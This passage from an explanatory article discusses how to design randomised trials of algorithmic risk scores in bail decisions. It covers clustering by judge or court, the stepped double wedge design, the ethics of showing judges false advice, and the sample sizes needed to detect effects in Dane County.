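The usual remedy is to randomise units larger than a case. If some judges always have the score and others never do, nothing a judge learns from it can affect the comparison group, unless judges talk to each other. If they do, or if they compete for scarce resources such as places in a supervision programme, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites. A small court can instead alternate weeks with and without the score, so that judges don't compare scored and unscored defendants on the same day, but what a judge learns in weeks with the score can still affect her decisions in weeks without it.

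All these designs need more cases, because decisions by the same judge or court resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated decisions. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of cases in each unit and r is the share of all the variation in decisions that comes from differences between units. If r is 0.02 and judges agree with the score 70% of the time on average, individual judges' rates typically differ from that average by about 6.5 points. The table starts from a trial that needs 1,000 cases in each group when it randomises cases. The values of r are invented.

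| What the court randomises | Cases in each unit | r | Cases needed per group | Units needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weeks | 43 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 33 |
| Judges | 100 | 0.02 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Courts | 1,000 | 0.02 | 21,000 | 21 |

Waiting for each judge to hear more cases doesn't solve the problem, because with r at 0.02, fewer than 20 judges per group would not be enough however many cases they decided. In Colorado, randomising workers would not have worked at any sample size, because team membership changed from day to day and workers with the score would have sat at the same table as workers without it.

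Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate design, the stepped double wedge. Some decision-makers always have the aid, some never do, some gain it partway through the trial, and some lose it partway. Comparing these groups gives all four cells of the accuracy table above, so researchers can see whether people improve with practice or lose skill. Monthly steps over a year produce 24 schedules, so the trial needs at least 24 decision-makers and preferably many more.

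A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one if chance affects it less. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who come to agree with an aid more as they use it. Their design became more accurate than randomising cases at about 175 decision-makers if constant use raised agreement by 20 points over first use, but at nearly 3,700 if it raised agreement by only 5 points. For an ordinary county court, randomising cases and accepting some bias may be the best choice.

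### Trials with very few judges

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 examined whether the aid's effect changed with repeated use. About three quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used vignettes, so field trials are not the only ones with this gap. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, but the median among those that randomised cases was 27.5, and the smallest had one. (An AI tool did most of the screening, and one researcher corrected its work, so the counts may contain some errors.)

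In the Dane County trial, one commissioner heard most of the cases. More of his cases would make the estimate of his response to the score more precise, but would not show how much commissioners differ. If he was unusually willing to let a score change his decisions, the trial would show a larger effect than most courts could expect.

Randomising judges doesn't help when a court has so few of them. Suppose a court has four judges and gives two of them the score. There are six ways to choose those two. Even if they agree with the score far more than the other two do, two of the six choices split the judges into the same pairs, one with the roles reversed, so the p-value can't fall below 0.33. The minimum is 0.10 with six judges and drops below 0.05 only with eight. A trial with fewer judges could get a significant result only by adding assumptions, for example that the judges would have behaved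 alike without the score.

### The bar on false advice

Even without interference, a trial that shows judges one score can't distinguish trust in good advice from deference to any recommendation. Researchers running online studies separate the two by planting errors in the advice, but doing this in a courtroom would put defendants and victims at risk without their consent. Withholding a score is easier to justify because nobody knows before the trial whether the score helps. Field researchers therefore vary who gets the advice without changing its content.

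*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* addresses this with a simulation. The PSA's recommendations matched defendants' recorded behaviour only about 54% of the time, so the researchers corrected some of the wrong ones and calculated how artificial judges would respond to a more accurate aid. Real judges might respond differently. Researchers can observe real responses to wrong scores when a technical fault occurs, as in Allegheny County, but they can't choose the errors or spread them evenly.

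A court could also randomise which of two models' scores a judge sees. If the models were equally accurate overall but made different recommendations in 15% of cases, this would show how far judges follow the recommendation itself, without giving anyone advice known to be false. The paper calls for trials that compare several models or cutoffs in this way. They would have to be large because only the cases where the models disagree are informative. At that 15% rate, a trial that needs 1,000 such cases per group would have to include about 6,700 cases per group. It would also leave out the most revealing test, which is how judges respond to plainly wrong advice.

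### How many cases a trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting an effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of cases they need in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 75.6%, about the size of the one in Dane County, would take 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.184) ÷ 0.056², or about 1,000, cases per group. The formula squares the difference, so if interference halved the measured rise, the trial would need about four times as many cases, or about 4,000 per group.

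Outcomes such as rearrest need far larger samples:

| Change to detect | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| Agreement rises from 70% to 75.6% | 1,000 |
| Rearrest falls from 27% to 25% | 7,500 |
| Rearrest falls from 27% to 26.72% | 400,000 |

The last row is the most realistic for Dane County. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail affects the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If the score changes 5.6% of decisions, and does so equally often for people who respond to bail and people who don't, it can change the outcome in at most 0.056 × 0.05 = 0.28% of cases. This maximum assumes that every change prevents a crime, but the PSA made some decisions more lenient and others stricter. At the first year's rate of 2,262 arrests, Dane County would need about 350 years to collect enough cases.

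### What a null result on outcomes reveals about reliance

If the commissioner had followed the PSA every time he saw it, he would have changed about 30% of his decisions, since he disagreed with it that often when he could not see it. With the same 5% of people responding to bail, rearrests could have fallen by at most 1.5 points, and detecting that would take about 13,500 cases per group. At the first year's rate, the whole 30-month trial would have had about 2,800. The trial would therefore probably have found no significant effect on rearrest whether he always ignored the PSA or always followed it. Measuring how much he relied on it requires looking at his decisions, where 1,000 cases per group are enough.

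The null result does provide strong evidence that the PSA did not come close to identifying exactly the people for whom bail makes a difference, however much the commissioner relied on it. If it had led him to set bail for exactly those people, and he would otherwise have released them all on signature bonds, rearrests could have fallen by 5 points, from 27% to 22%. A trial needs only about 1,150 cases per group to detect a fall that large, so Dane County's trial would almost certainly have detected it.

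A null result on decisions is better evidence that people made little use of an aid, but it isn't proof. Decisions that followed the aid may have balanced out decisions that went against it, or an early benefit may have turned into harm before the trial ended. A judge may also have learned the formula so well that she applied it with or without the printout. The score would then have influenced her decisions in both groups, so they would look the same. The only sign of its influence would be a change from the years before the trial, which any other reform of that period could also explain.
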